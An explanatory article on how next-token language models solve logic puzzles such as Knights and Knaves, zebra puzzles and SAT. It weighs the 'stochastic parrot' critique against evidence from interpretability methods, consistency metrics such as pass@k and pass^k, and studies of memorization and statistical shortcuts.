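# How a next-word predictor can solve logic puzzles consistently, and how far the explanations go

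## The "stochastic parrot" claim and how a language model answers a puzzle

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers train it on a huge amount of writing, split into tokens (words or parts of words), by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives a high probability to the token that comes next. They don't program rules of logic into it. Yet models that start out this way now solve many logic puzzles, including ones where the answer must satisfy every clue and one wrong inference makes the whole solution wrong. Researchers disagree about how. Some credit patterns that recur in the training text. Others look for procedures inside the network that carry out steps of deduction, or attribute the success mainly to the intermediate text that a model generates before its answer.

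*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper about the risks of ever larger language models, gives the best-known sceptical account. Critics took the term "stochastic parrot" from its title to describe a system that strings words together by probability without understanding them. Whether the term fits a system that solves puzzles depends on which of several claims the speaker means, and on how the network gets from the clues to the answer.

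### The puzzles

Four kinds of puzzle recur in this research, largely because a program can generate them by the thousand and check every answer mechanically.

In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies, and the solver must work out who is which from what they say. For example, A says, "B is a knave," and B says, "We are both knights." Two people can be knights or knaves in four combinations. A statement fits a combination if it is true and its speaker is a knight, or if it is false and its speaker is a knave.

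| A | B | A: "B is a knave" | B: "We are both knights" | B, changed: "We are of different kinds" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knight | fails | fits | fails |
| knight | knave | fits | fits | fails |
| knave | knight | fits | fails | fits |
| knave | knave | fails | fits | fits |

Only one row fits the original statements, the one in which A is a knight and B is a knave. A knight can call B a knave only if B is one, and a knave can do so only if B is a knight, so A and B must be of different kinds. They therefore cannot both be knights, which means B has lied. If B instead says "We are of different kinds," B's statement is true, so B is the knight and A is the knave. A solver that repeats the familiar answer will be wrong about both people.

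In a logic grid puzzle, also known as a zebra puzzle or Einstein's riddle, the solver assigns attributes to positions. For example, the puzzle might have five houses in a row, each with its own colour, owner, drink, pet and trade, and clues such as "the baker lives next to the red house". Each kind of attribute can be arranged in 5! = 120 orders, so the five kinds together allow 120⁵ arrangements, about 25 billion, before any clue applies. Sudoku is a similar puzzle with numbers. The solver fills a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once, and a well-made puzzle has exactly one solution.

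Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, is the basic logical form into which the other three puzzles can all be translated. A SAT problem has variables that are true or false, and clauses, each a list of alternatives of which at least one must hold. The solver must find values that satisfy every clause or show that none exist. Write *a* for "A is a knight" and *b* for "B is a knight", with ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", and the original example becomes three clauses: (a ∨ b), (¬a ∨ ¬b), (a ∨ ¬b). Changing B's statement replaces only (a ∨ ¬b), with (¬a). A problem this small is trivial, but no known method is fast on every large one, so researchers can make SAT problems about as hard as they like.

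### What the parrot claim denies

Bender and colleagues define a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training text, guided by "probabilistic information about how they combine" and "without any reference to meaning". They deny that the output reflects an intention to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind. They argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, while training text contains only the forms. If the output seems coherent, they say, the reader has supplied the coherence out of a lifelong habit of interpreting other people. They also cite experiments in which researchers removed accidental cues from language-understanding tests, as evidence that the high scores had depended on those cues.

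The part of the "stochastic parrot" claim most relevant to puzzles is that language models have no world model. The "world" of the running example contains two people, each of one kind or the other, and whether anything inside a network keeps track of them is an empirical question.

People now use the phrase to mean many other things. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, counts at least seven claims under the label and complains that critics who lose the argument over one can move to another without acknowledging it. The essay is openly hostile to the slogan, but its list is useful because only some of the claims lead to a prediction about puzzles.

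The crudest of them treats a language model as a table of word transitions. N-gram models, the standard technique before neural networks took over, were tables of this kind. They predict each word from the few words before it, usually five or fewer. Such a table cannot favour the right word in both the original puzzle and the changed one. If the answer so far reads "Therefore, A is a", a table that uses only those four words gives "knight" the same odds in both puzzles, although the right answers are opposite. According to the essay, Bender and colleagues' wording describes a device of this sort. A reader who replied to the essay thinks this is unfair, and the paper supports that objection. Bender and colleagues distinguish n-gram models from transformers, the network design behind current language models, and say that transformers take in far longer stretches of text.

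A transformer is technically still a transition system, since its next-token probabilities depend only on the text in its window. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,000, the number of possible windows has about 4,700 digits. No training text could fill in a table of that size, so the network has to compute its probabilities by some general rule, and the dispute is about what that rule is like.

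Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested the broader hypothesis that token co-occurrence and surface syntax ultimately explain everything a model does. They described invented languages to several models in plain English, without sample outputs. They chose features that are rare or absent in real text, so that following the description would produce different outputs from following familiar word statistics. They generated 50 outputs for each rule in each of five set-ups, including one with a base model, which is trained only to predict text. For every rule at least one model clearly followed the description, and for most rules most models did. Some outputs matched a translation key exactly.

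This counts against surface statistics as a complete explanation. It is weaker evidence about deduction, because obeying one strange instruction differs from combining several clues. Zimmerman and colleagues' preprint covers only some of their planned rules, and they don't claim to have shown human-like understanding or to know the mechanism. They also concede that if "pattern" can mean a pattern at any level of abstraction, then everything a model does is pattern matching, and the useful question is which patterns it has learned.

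A subtler criticism is that the answers may be right but no reasoning produces them. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) describes language models as having a "stochastic core" that appears to perform abduction, which is inference to the best explanation. Such claims are testable only when someone says which internal process would count as reasoning. Researchers can check, for instance, whether the network forms an intermediate result about B and uses it to settle A. But if no finding about the network would ever satisfy the critic, the claim is no longer about puzzles. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) similarly objects that settling what kind of thing a model is does not settle how capable it is.

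The claim with the clearest predictions is that models are brittle. On this view, training produces a competence that works on problems close to the training text and breaks down on problems far from it. The changed form of the running example tests this claim, because a brittle solver would handle the familiar version and fail on the variant. There is good evidence that models do sometimes match patterns in this way.

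### Meaning, accountability and Mitchell's restatement

People also use the phrase "stochastic parrot" to make claims that no puzzle score can test. One, made in a Scientific American article, is that skill with textual patterns gives a model no access to the world the words refer to. That may well be so, but Knights and Knaves needs no such access. The puzzle stays the same if two nonsense words, defined the same way, replace "knight" and "knave". Another claim concerns accountability. Bender and colleagues worry that synthetic text enters conversations with nobody answerable for its truth, and on some philosophical views, being answerable for what one says is part of reasoning. An ordinary SAT solver, the kind of program engineers use to check circuit designs, can be flawless at its task without having contact with the world or being answerable for its output. Flawless answers from a language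 model would therefore not affect either objection.

In *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), an interview with the Spanish news site El Español, Bender still says that readers imagine a mind behind a language model's text because people draw on context and knowledge when they write, and that there is no such mind behind the model's text.

Her co-author Margaret Mitchell returned to the phrase in a 2026 blog post, "No, AI is not a stochastic parrot". According to *Hunting undead stochastic parrots*, a critic's essay, Mitchell now distinguishes language models from the "AI systems" that companies build with them, and says that such systems are not stochastic parrots. She defends the phrase as a guard against concluding from fluent language that human-like thought or understanding must have produced it. A commenter under the essay quotes a further passage, apparently from the same post, that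 explains the "parroting": training rewards a model for predicting each next piece of text, and the finished model generates short spans according to how probable they are as continuations. The passage adds that this is not verbatim playback. *Hunting undead stochastic parrots* accepts the warning but replies that it doesn't establish what goes on inside a model, which requires separate evidence.

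Mitchell's distinction between a model and a system matters for interpreting puzzle results. A system that can run code might translate the clues into SAT clauses and hand them to a conventional solver. Its success would then be evidence that the model can translate clues, but very little evidence of deduction inside the network. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, gives an example from genomics. After researchers connected the language model Codex to public databases, it scored 0.83 on a benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

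The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) notes that the phrase was coined for models that had learned only to predict text, when further training for particular tasks was still new. Developers now train models further on worked instructions and human preference ratings, and they give reasoning models practice at writing long intermediate steps. Lin stresses that instruction and preference training alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so one cannot remove this training to recover the original text predictor. Mechanically, though, the trained model still only produces a probability for each possible next token.

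### From clues to answer, one token at a time

Suppose a prompt contains the running example and ends with "Therefore, A is a". The software splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector for each, typically a list of thousands of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer updates every vector. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. It can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, called the representation space.

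Each layer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. To update a position, a head scores how well that position matches itself and each earlier position, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds information from those positions in proportion to the weights. If a head updating the last position in the prompt puts nearly all its weight on the word "knave" in A's statement, it brings information about that word to the position where the model is about to produce its answer. The feed-forward network can then combine the information that the heads have gathered at that position.

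After the last layer the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score *z* for every token in its vocabulary, and then into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *T* is the temperature, which the operator sets. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most probable tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Lin insists on distinguishing this distribution from any text generated from it, because a separate decoding rule chooses each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, sometimes only from a shortlist of the most probable.

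The software then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. The weights stay fixed throughout, and only the text changes. If the model produces "A is a knave" by mistake, it computes all later tokens from text that contains the mistake. Because the number of layers is fixed, the model can do only a limited number of computation steps in a row before it must produce a token, which is one reason why writing out intermediate steps helps with harder puzzles.

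### What chance does to an answer

A language model can be reliable even though its last step is a random draw, because how often the draw goes wrong depends on the probabilities that the layers have computed. Suppose that after "Therefore, A is a" the score for "knight" is 7 higher than the score for "knave", and no other token has a real chance. At temperature 1 the odds in favour of "knight" are e⁷ to 1, so the model produces "knave" about once in 1,100 draws. At temperature 0.5 it does so about once in 1.2 million. If the gap is only 0.5, the model produces "knave" 38 per cent of the time at temperature 1.

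Greedy decoding removes the randomness, apart from small numerical differences between computers, and would output "knight" in all of these cases. In the changed puzzle "knight" is wrong, so if the network still scores it higher, greedy decoding makes the same error on every run. That error comes from the network's layers, not from random sampling.

Long answers are a more serious worry. If each token has a 0.1 per cent chance of introducing an error that ruins the answer, and these errors are independent and can't be corrected, a 1,000-token answer avoids such errors only 37 per cent of the time. If the chance is 0.001 per cent, it avoids them 99 per cent of the time. These assumptions are too pessimistic for real puzzle answers, because much of the randomness affects harmless choices, such as whether to write "so" or "therefore", and a later line can correct an earlier one.

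Computer science has long had reliable procedures that use chance. One family of SAT methods starts with random values for the variables and changes one at a time, partly at random, until every clause holds. Such a method may run for a long time without finding a solution, but it never returns a wrong one. Whether a language model does anything comparable is an empirical question that can't be settled by calling the model "stochastic".

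### Probes and activation patching

Researchers study what a model's layers compute by examining its hidden states. One of the two main methods is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a fact from those states. To test whether a model represents A's kind, they might run it on thousands of Knights and Knaves puzzles, record the hidden state at one token and one layer, and train a probe to separate the puzzles where A is a knight from those where A is a knave. If the probe also works on new puzzles, the hidden states contain the information, but the model may not use it. An elaborate probe can even solve the puzzle itself from clues in the hidden state, so researchers keep probes simple.

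Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state by replacing that state. Researchers run the model on two closely matched puzzles, such as the original example and its changed form, ideally worded so that the tokens line up. They then rerun the original, replacing the hidden state at one token and one layer with the one from the changed puzzle. If the model's preference shifts from "A is a knight" towards "A is a knave", that state carried something the answer depends on. If the preference doesn't shift, the state may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may hold the same information.

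How much researchers learn from a patch depends on where they apply it. Overwriting the final position's state after the last layer always transfers the whole answer, because the model computes its scores from that state alone, so researchers learn nothing from it. Patching earlier layers, or the output of a single attention head, is more informative. By repeating such patches across the network, researchers can sometimes isolate a circuit, a small set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

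## What counts as consistent, and how it is measured

To explain what makes a model solve puzzles consistently, researchers first need to distinguish a consistent solver from one that is just often right. The word "reliable" covers at least four properties, and a model can have some of them without the others.

### Four properties

In the running example, A says "B is a knave" and B says "We are both knights". A model might give the same answer every time it gets this puzzle. It might keep that answer when only the wording changes, such as when "saint" and "sinner" replace "knight" and "knave". It might still be right when B instead says "We are of different kinds", which changes the correct answer. And its answer might fit every statement in the puzzle.

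The first two properties don't guarantee a correct answer, since a model under greedy decoding can make the same error on every run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measure repeatability separately from correctness in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They run agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, several times on each task. Their measure, outcome consistency, is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. It equals 1 if all the runs succeed or all of them fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed, so a model that always fails a puzzle is perfectly consistent on it by this measure. They treat stability under rewording as a separate property, robustness.

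Changing a puzzle's logic tests something different from changing its wording, because it can change the answer. *Logic-RL* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on Knights and Knaves puzzles, has an example of each. Zoey says, "Oliver is not a knight," and Oliver says, "Oliver is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave." Zoey must be a knave whether Oliver is lying or telling the truth, so her statement is false and Oliver is a knight. Putting Oliver's statement first doesn't change the answer. But if Zoey instead says, "Oliver is a knight or Zoey is a knight," she is still a knave, so her new statement is false and Oliver is a knave too.

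A model that repeats the old answer is wrong about Oliver but right about Zoey. Scoring each person separately would give it half marks for an answer that contradicts the clues. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, therefore count an answer as correct only if it identifies every character correctly. In their notation, *Bᵢ* means that person *i* tells the truth, and *Sᵢ* is what that person says. The condition *Bᵢ* ⇔ *Sᵢ* (both true or both false) must hold for every person. This is much stricter than scoring by person. A model that is right about each of eight people 95 per cent of the time, independently, gets all eight right only 66 per cent of the time.

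If a puzzle has only one solution, an answer that violates no clue is correct. But Xie and colleagues estimate that only about 30 per cent of the eight-person puzzles their program generates at random have a unique solution. If a puzzle has several solutions, a model could give different answers on different runs without violating a clue.

### Repeated attempts

Accuracy is the share of puzzles a model solves, often with one attempt at each. To learn more, researchers run each puzzle several times and measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts is correct, and pass^k, the probability that all *k* are. Pass@k comes from research on code generation, where automatic tests can pick out a working program from several candidates. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that deal with simulated customers, introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where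 one success in several attempts isn't enough.

Nobody knows a model's true chance of solving a given puzzle, so researchers estimate both measures from *n* recorded attempts, of which *c* are correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator counts all the ways to choose *k* attempts from the *n*. For pass@k, the numerator counts the choices with only wrong attempts, and for pass^k, it counts those with only correct ones. Suppose a model gets a puzzle right on 8 of 10 attempts. There are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of them contain only correct ones, so pass^3 is 56/120, or 0.47. Only two attempts were wrong, so every choice of three includes at least one correct attempt, and pass@3 is 1.00. (Cubing 0.8 would give 0.51 for pass^3, but that shortcut overestimates it on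 average.) A benchmark score is the average of these values over all the puzzles.

For logic puzzles, pass@k can make an unreliable program look very good. A program that guesses at random on two-person Knights and Knaves puzzles with one solution is right a quarter of the time. Its pass@16 is 0.99, while its pass^16 is less than one in a billion. A high pass@k is useful if a separate program can check the candidate answers, which is easy for these puzzles, but then getting the right answer depends partly on the checker.

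Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, put the two measures on one scale. Their G-Pass@k is the probability that at least a fraction τ of the *k* attempts is correct:

$$\text{G-Pass@}k_\tau = \sum_{j=\lceil \tau k \rceil}^{k} \frac{\binom{c}{j}\binom{n-c}{k-j}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

Here ⌈τk⌉ is τ*k* rounded up to a whole number. With τ at 0.5 in the example, at least two of the three attempts must be right. This holds for 112 of the 120 choices, which gives 0.93. Setting τ to 1 gives pass^k, and letting it approach 0 gives pass@k. Liu and colleagues average the measure over thresholds above one half to get a single score, mG-Pass@k.

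Researchers ran models 48 times on each problem in a competition mathematics set. DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, solved 81.1 per cent under greedy decoding, but its chance of getting all 16 sampled attempts right averaged 69.5 per cent. For GPT-4o the figures were 44.8 and 22.2 per cent. Part of each gap may come from the difference between greedy decoding and sampling. Much newer models have since replaced both.

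A handful of attempts can't establish a very high success rate. A model whose true rate on a puzzle is 80 per cent will get ten out of ten about one time in nine, and the formula above will then put its pass^3 at 1. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, recommend estimating the underlying success rate with an explicit margin of uncertainty. If all rates are assumed equally plausible before testing, ten successes out of ten give an estimate of 11/12, or about 0.92. They also found that when pass@k was used to rank 11 models on two sets of 30 competition problems, the ranking often failed to settle even within 80 attempts per problem.

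### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose one model always solves the same 90 per cent of puzzles and always fails the rest, while another solves every puzzle 90 per cent of the time. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two, which is one of Rabanser and colleagues' main criticisms of it. The other measures do, including a ratio from *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in Southeast Asian languages, which divides pass^k by accuracy to separate repeatability from average success.

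| Measure | Always solves the same 90% | Solves every puzzle 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@8 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| pass^8 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| pass^8 divided by accuracy | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 |

A model that always solved the same tenth of the puzzles would also score 1.00 in the last two rows, so those scores mean little unless accuracy is reported with them.

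These two models are the extreme cases. For any model with accuracy *a*, pass^k lies between *a*ᵏ and *a*, and it reaches the lower limit only if every puzzle is equally hard for the model. A real model's position between these limits is evidence about how it works. If it fails on the same puzzles every time, those puzzles have some feature it can't handle. If its failures are scattered, it probably has a procedure that works but sometimes makes mistakes, and a majority vote over several attempts would remove most of the errors.

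### The consistency ratio and the memorization score

To test whether a model has worked out a puzzle's answer or remembers it from training, Xie and colleagues change the puzzle slightly, since running the same puzzle again can't distinguish the two. Their program replaces one person's statement, or part of it, and makes sure that the new puzzle has a different solution, so a model that repeats the old answer fails. The program can also change only the wording. *How to Measure Memorization in Reasoning Tasks*, the study's project page, lists these changes: unusual names such as Elowen and Osiris, new names for the two kinds of people, a different order of statements, and swapped roles, so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth.

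The consistency ratio, CR, is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after such a change. The memorization score combines it with accuracy:

$$\text{memorization score} = \text{Acc} \times (1 - \text{CR})$$

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles and still solves 60 of those 90 after the change, its accuracy is 0.90, its consistency ratio is 0.67 and its memorization score is 0.30. The memorization score is the share of all puzzles that the model solved before the change but not after it. Xie and colleagues include accuracy because a model that solves almost no puzzles can't have memorized many. Such a model also gets a low score, so a low score is a sign of reasoning only when accuracy is high. Models that the team trained on eight-person puzzles scored around 0.5 on their training puzzles.

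When a model samples its answers, random errors raise its score, just as memorization does. A model that solves each puzzle 90 per cent of the time will solve about 90 of 100, and about 81 of those 90 after the change. Its score is 0.09, although it has memorized nothing. A random guesser on two-person puzzles will solve about 25 of 100, and about 6 of those 25 after the change, for a score of 0.19. To separate memorization from chance, researchers would also need to rerun the unchanged puzzles and count how many of the solved ones the model gets wrong the second time.

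### How errors compound over many steps

Errors compound over steps of deduction as they do over tokens. If each of 100 steps is right 99 per cent of the time, the whole chain is right 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent per step, that rises to 90 per cent. Solving the puzzle eight times in a row takes 800 correct steps, so a pass^8 of 0.90 requires an error rate of no more than about one in 7,600 steps.

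These figures again assume that errors are independent and that the model never repairs them. If 1 per cent of all steps are wrong but the errors all fall in a tenth of the puzzles, the model solves 90 per cent of puzzles instead of 37. Because errors can cluster and models can repair some of them, nobody can calculate a model's error rate per step from its accuracy alone, and a small error rate per step doesn't prove that the model will fail most long puzzles.

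### Rewording the question

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much wording matters by giving 13 models questions from four benchmarks. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA test factual knowledge, and GSM8K and MATH-500 test mathematics. GPT-4.1-mini wrote several paraphrases of each question. The researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original, had GPT-4.1-mini judge whether the rest asked exactly the same thing, and used another model to check that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. They used deterministic decoding so that differences between answers would come from the wording, not random sampling.

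Average accuracy barely moved, usually by less than five percentage points. Individual answers moved more. The mismatch rate is the share of questions where the grade for the original wording differs from the most common grade across all the wordings. It reached about 23 per cent for the worst combinations of model and benchmark. The flip rates show the direction of the change: how often a right answer becomes wrong by that majority, and how often one that was not right becomes right. The results for GPT-4.1, in per cent, show how these measures differ:

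| Benchmark | Right on original wording | Right on every wording | Mismatch rate | Right answers lost | Other answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 25.0 | 13.9 | 11.3 | 7.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 58.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 13.5 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 70.0 | 3.1 | 1.9 | 22.4 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 84.6 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 12.5 |

The last two columns are percentages of different groups. On MATH-500, only about eight answers were initially wrong, so 12.5 per cent is a single question.

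Gains and losses in accuracy from rewording can cancel out. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, was right on 16.9 per cent of TruthfulQA questions both on the original wording and by majority, yet its mismatch rate was 23.1 per cent. A measure that only compares average accuracy before and after rewording, such as the one Rabanser and colleagues use for robustness, would not detect these mismatches. The factual benchmarks grade answers as right, wrong or not attempted, and the flip rates imply that only about half of the mismatches involved a right answer. In the rest, the model switched between a wrong answer and no answer.

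Interpreting the "right on every wording" column needs more caution, because one bad paraphrase can make a whole question count as wrong. On GSM8K, human annotators agreed with the automatic check on 92.4 per cent of paraphrases. Each question had about eight, so if the disputed ones fell at random, nearly half the questions would contain at least one. Faghih and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter check, which raised agreement to about 97.7 per cent, and report that a substantial gap remained between a model's best and worst wordings. The size of the gap is still uncertain, because two results in the paper conflict. GPT-4.1's fall from 94 to 70 per cent on GSM8K means that it gave both right and wrong answers on at least 24 per cent of the questions, but another table lists the share with any disagreement as 15 per cent. The mismatch rate depends on a majority of wordings, so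 one faulty paraphrase affects it less.

Writing out long intermediate steps usually helped. With this mode on, the share of TruthfulQA questions that Qwen-3 32B answered correctly in every wording rose from 44.1 to 69.8 per cent. But its mismatch rate on SimpleQA also rose, from 15.0 to 20.5 per cent. That may be because SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, which a model can't work out by reasoning if it hasn't learned them.

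None of the four benchmarks contains logic puzzles, so the rates don't carry over to them. A Knights and Knaves puzzle states everything the solver needs, so recalling facts is no longer a source of instability. But paraphrasing can more easily change the puzzle's meaning, since moving one word turns "they are not both knights" into "they are both not knights". The study also never changes the logic of a question, and it doesn't sample repeated answers to the same wording, which is why Faghih and colleagues describe their measures as complementary to pass@k. They also argue that a correct answer to even one wording is strong evidence that the model has the relevant knowledge, because a lucky guess is so unlikely. That is reasonable for a question about a capital city, but it fails for a two-person puzzle with four possible answers.

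### The standard for a consistent solver

From here on, a model solves a class of puzzles consistently if it gives a complete answer that violates no clue on nearly every independent attempt at nearly every new puzzle in the class, and still does so when the wording or the logic changes. The class has to specify a puzzle size, because a model may meet this standard on puzzles with three people and fail it on puzzles with eight. Because "nearly" sets no exact threshold, consistency is a matter of degree, which pass^k can express.

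The standard applies only to answers, not to how a solver reaches them. A conventional SAT solver meets it on puzzles it has time to finish, and a language model could in principle meet it by any of the routes researchers have proposed. When researchers report only accuracy on single attempts, that figure still limits the possible values of pass^k. At 99 per cent accuracy, pass^8 must lie between 0.92 and 0.99, whereas at 70 per cent it could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.70.

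## Matching familiar patterns

A model could meet this standard on small puzzles without working anything out if its training text contained enough similar solved puzzles. Puzzle writers reuse a few types of clue, such as "the baker lives next to the red house", and these lead to the same short deductions. A new puzzle rarely matches an old one as a whole, but a model that had learned thousands of these deductions could solve it by joining pieces of old solutions. This sceptical account is harder to dismiss than the idea that models recite whole answers, because it also explains success on new puzzles.

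### Solutions as graphs

Dziri, Lu and colleagues, in *Faith and Fate* (2023), developed this account for multiplication, logic grid puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. They describe a solution as a computation graph, in which the nodes are intermediate results and the edges are operations that lead from a step's inputs to its output. In a logic grid puzzle, the graph starts from the clues, goes through partly filled tables and ends at the complete table. Each operation finds the smallest set of clues that settles at least one empty cell, then fills in the cells those clues settle.

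One of their puzzles has three houses in a row, occupied by Eric, Peter and Arnold, who have different sports and cars. There are six clues:

1. The Ford owner loves tennis.
2. Arnold is in the third house.
3. The Camry owner lives directly to the left of the Ford owner.
4. Eric owns the Camry.
5. Eric loves basketball.
6. The tennis lover and the soccer lover are neighbours.

| Step | Clues used | What the step settles |
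|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | Arnold is in house 3 |
| 2 | 5 and 6 | Eric, with basketball, is in house 1, so Peter is in house 2 |
| 3 | 4 | The Camry is at house 1 |
| 4 | 3 | The Ford is at house 2, so the Tesla is at house 3 |
| 5 | 1 | Tennis is at house 2, so soccer is at house 3 |

Only step 2 takes much thought. If the tennis and soccer lovers are neighbours, the basketball lover must be at one end of the row. Arnold is at the right end, so Eric is at the left.

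A deductive solver infers that Eric is in house 1 from the meaning of "neighbours". A pattern matcher could write the same line because its training text had several three-house puzzles where two items were neighbours and the solution then put the third at the free end. Dziri and colleagues call this linearized subgraph matching. A subgraph is a piece of the solution, such as steps 1 and 2, and "linearized" means that the graph is written as a sequence of lines, each after the lines it depends on. The matcher would go wrong on a street of four houses, where two neighbours no longer force a third person to an end.

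### The evidence from puzzles

In their most direct test of the idea, Dziri and colleagues examined solutions from GPT-3, an OpenAI model they had trained further on the task. For each step in a solution, they counted how often the whole chain of computation leading to it occurred in the training examples. The chains behind correct answers occurred much more often than those behind wrong ones. The test covered only multiplication and the list problem, so the evidence for puzzles is less direct.

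Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* reports that in early 2023 GPT-4 solved every puzzle with two houses and two attributes, 10 per cent of those with four of each, and none with five of each. When Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 41,000 puzzles with up to four houses and four attributes, it solved nearly all new puzzles of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. The same happened when they trained it on worked steps like those in the table. A general elimination rule would also have applied to the larger puzzles.

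These models are long out of date, and failure on larger problems has other possible causes. Quanta Magazine describes a model that learned to add 20-digit numbers but got only about 3 per cent of 100-digit sums right. When researchers attached extra information about position to each digit, the figure rose to 98 per cent. The original model may have failed because it could not track the digits' positions, not because it had no rule for adding them.

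Dziri and colleagues also examined the steps GPT-4 wrote. In many of the puzzle steps, the model filled a cell correctly but gave wrong reasoning for it. They call this a restoration error and take it as a sign of memorization. The model may instead have guessed, since a guess between two remaining candidates is right half the time, or it may have worked out the cell in a way the text didn't show. They couldn't check because they had no access to the hidden states.

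They also expect compounding errors to defeat these models on long problems, and their calculation allows for lucky recoveries. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a wrong state becomes right again by luck with probability at most *c*. Then *sₙ*, the chance of being right after *n* steps, satisfies

$$s_n \le (1-\epsilon-c)\,s_{n-1} + c$$

and this bound falls towards *c*/(*c* + ε). If ε is 1 per cent and *c* is 0.1 per cent, the limit is 9 per cent. But if the model could notice and repair a tenth of its wrong states at each step, the same formula would give 91 per cent. The pessimistic conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that recovery happens only by accident.

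### Right answers from counting

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* that a model can score close to 100 per cent on logic problems without having learned the logic. They used BERT, an early transformer that reads a whole text at once, and a class of problems they named SimpleLogic. Each problem lists facts, such as "Alice is kind", and rules, such as "if kind and quiet, then brave". The task is to decide whether another adjective follows. A simple procedure called forward chaining always finds the answer. It applies every rule whose conditions are all known, adds the results to the facts, and repeats until nothing new appears.

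BERT can do this. Zhang and colleagues set its weights by hand so that the first layer sorted the input and each later layer did one round of forward chaining. This version solved every problem that needed ten rounds or fewer.

They then trained ordinary BERT models, each on 560,000 examples, which they generated in two ways. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random and computes the answer. The "answers first" method decides which adjectives are true and then picks facts and rules that agree. Either method can produce any problem in the class. The table gives accuracy in per cent by the number of rounds a problem needs. Guessing would score about 50.

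| Trained on | Tested on | 0 rounds | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Answers first, with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

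The laws of logic are the same in every row, so a model that had learned forward chaining would have done equally well throughout.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the high scores to statistical features, which are properties of a problem that correlate with the answer without determining it. One such feature is the number of rules. Adding a rule can create a proof but never destroy one, so the more rules a problem has, the more likely it is that the adjective follows. Among the rules-first problems, the answer was "true" for about 50 per cent of those with 38 rules and 93 per cent of those with 80. Combinations of features can predict the answer better. With 15 facts, the answer was "true" 91 per cent of the time. With 15 facts, 58 rules and a certain average rule length, it was "true" 99 per cent of the time, so a program could get almost all of those problems right just by counting.

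To test whether BERT relied on the number of rules, the researchers built a training set in which that number no longer predicted the answer for problems with up to 80 rules. The old rules-first model scored 88.3 per cent on six-round problems from this set, down from 95.5. A model trained on the new set scored 68.1 per cent on answers-first problems, compared with 57.3 for the old model. So BERT had been using the count, and removing that cue helped, but the new model was still far from reliable. Removing several features at once quickly becomes impractical, because the generator has to discard most of the problems it produces.

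The result is less damning for short proofs. The rules-first model still scored over 99 per cent on answers-first problems that needed two rounds, which suggests it had learned something close to the right procedure for short chains. But the answers-first model was near chance at two rounds.

A yes-or-no question also suits this kind of shortcut unusually well. Weaker versions of the shortcut exist in other puzzles, although counting clues won't reveal who owns the zebra. In the running example, B's claim "We are both knights" fits three of the four combinations. A is a knight in two of those three, and B is a knave in two. A solver that ignored A's statement and picked each person's more likely kind would get the puzzle right. If A said "We are of the same kind" instead, the only solution would be two knights, and the same solver would be wrong about B.

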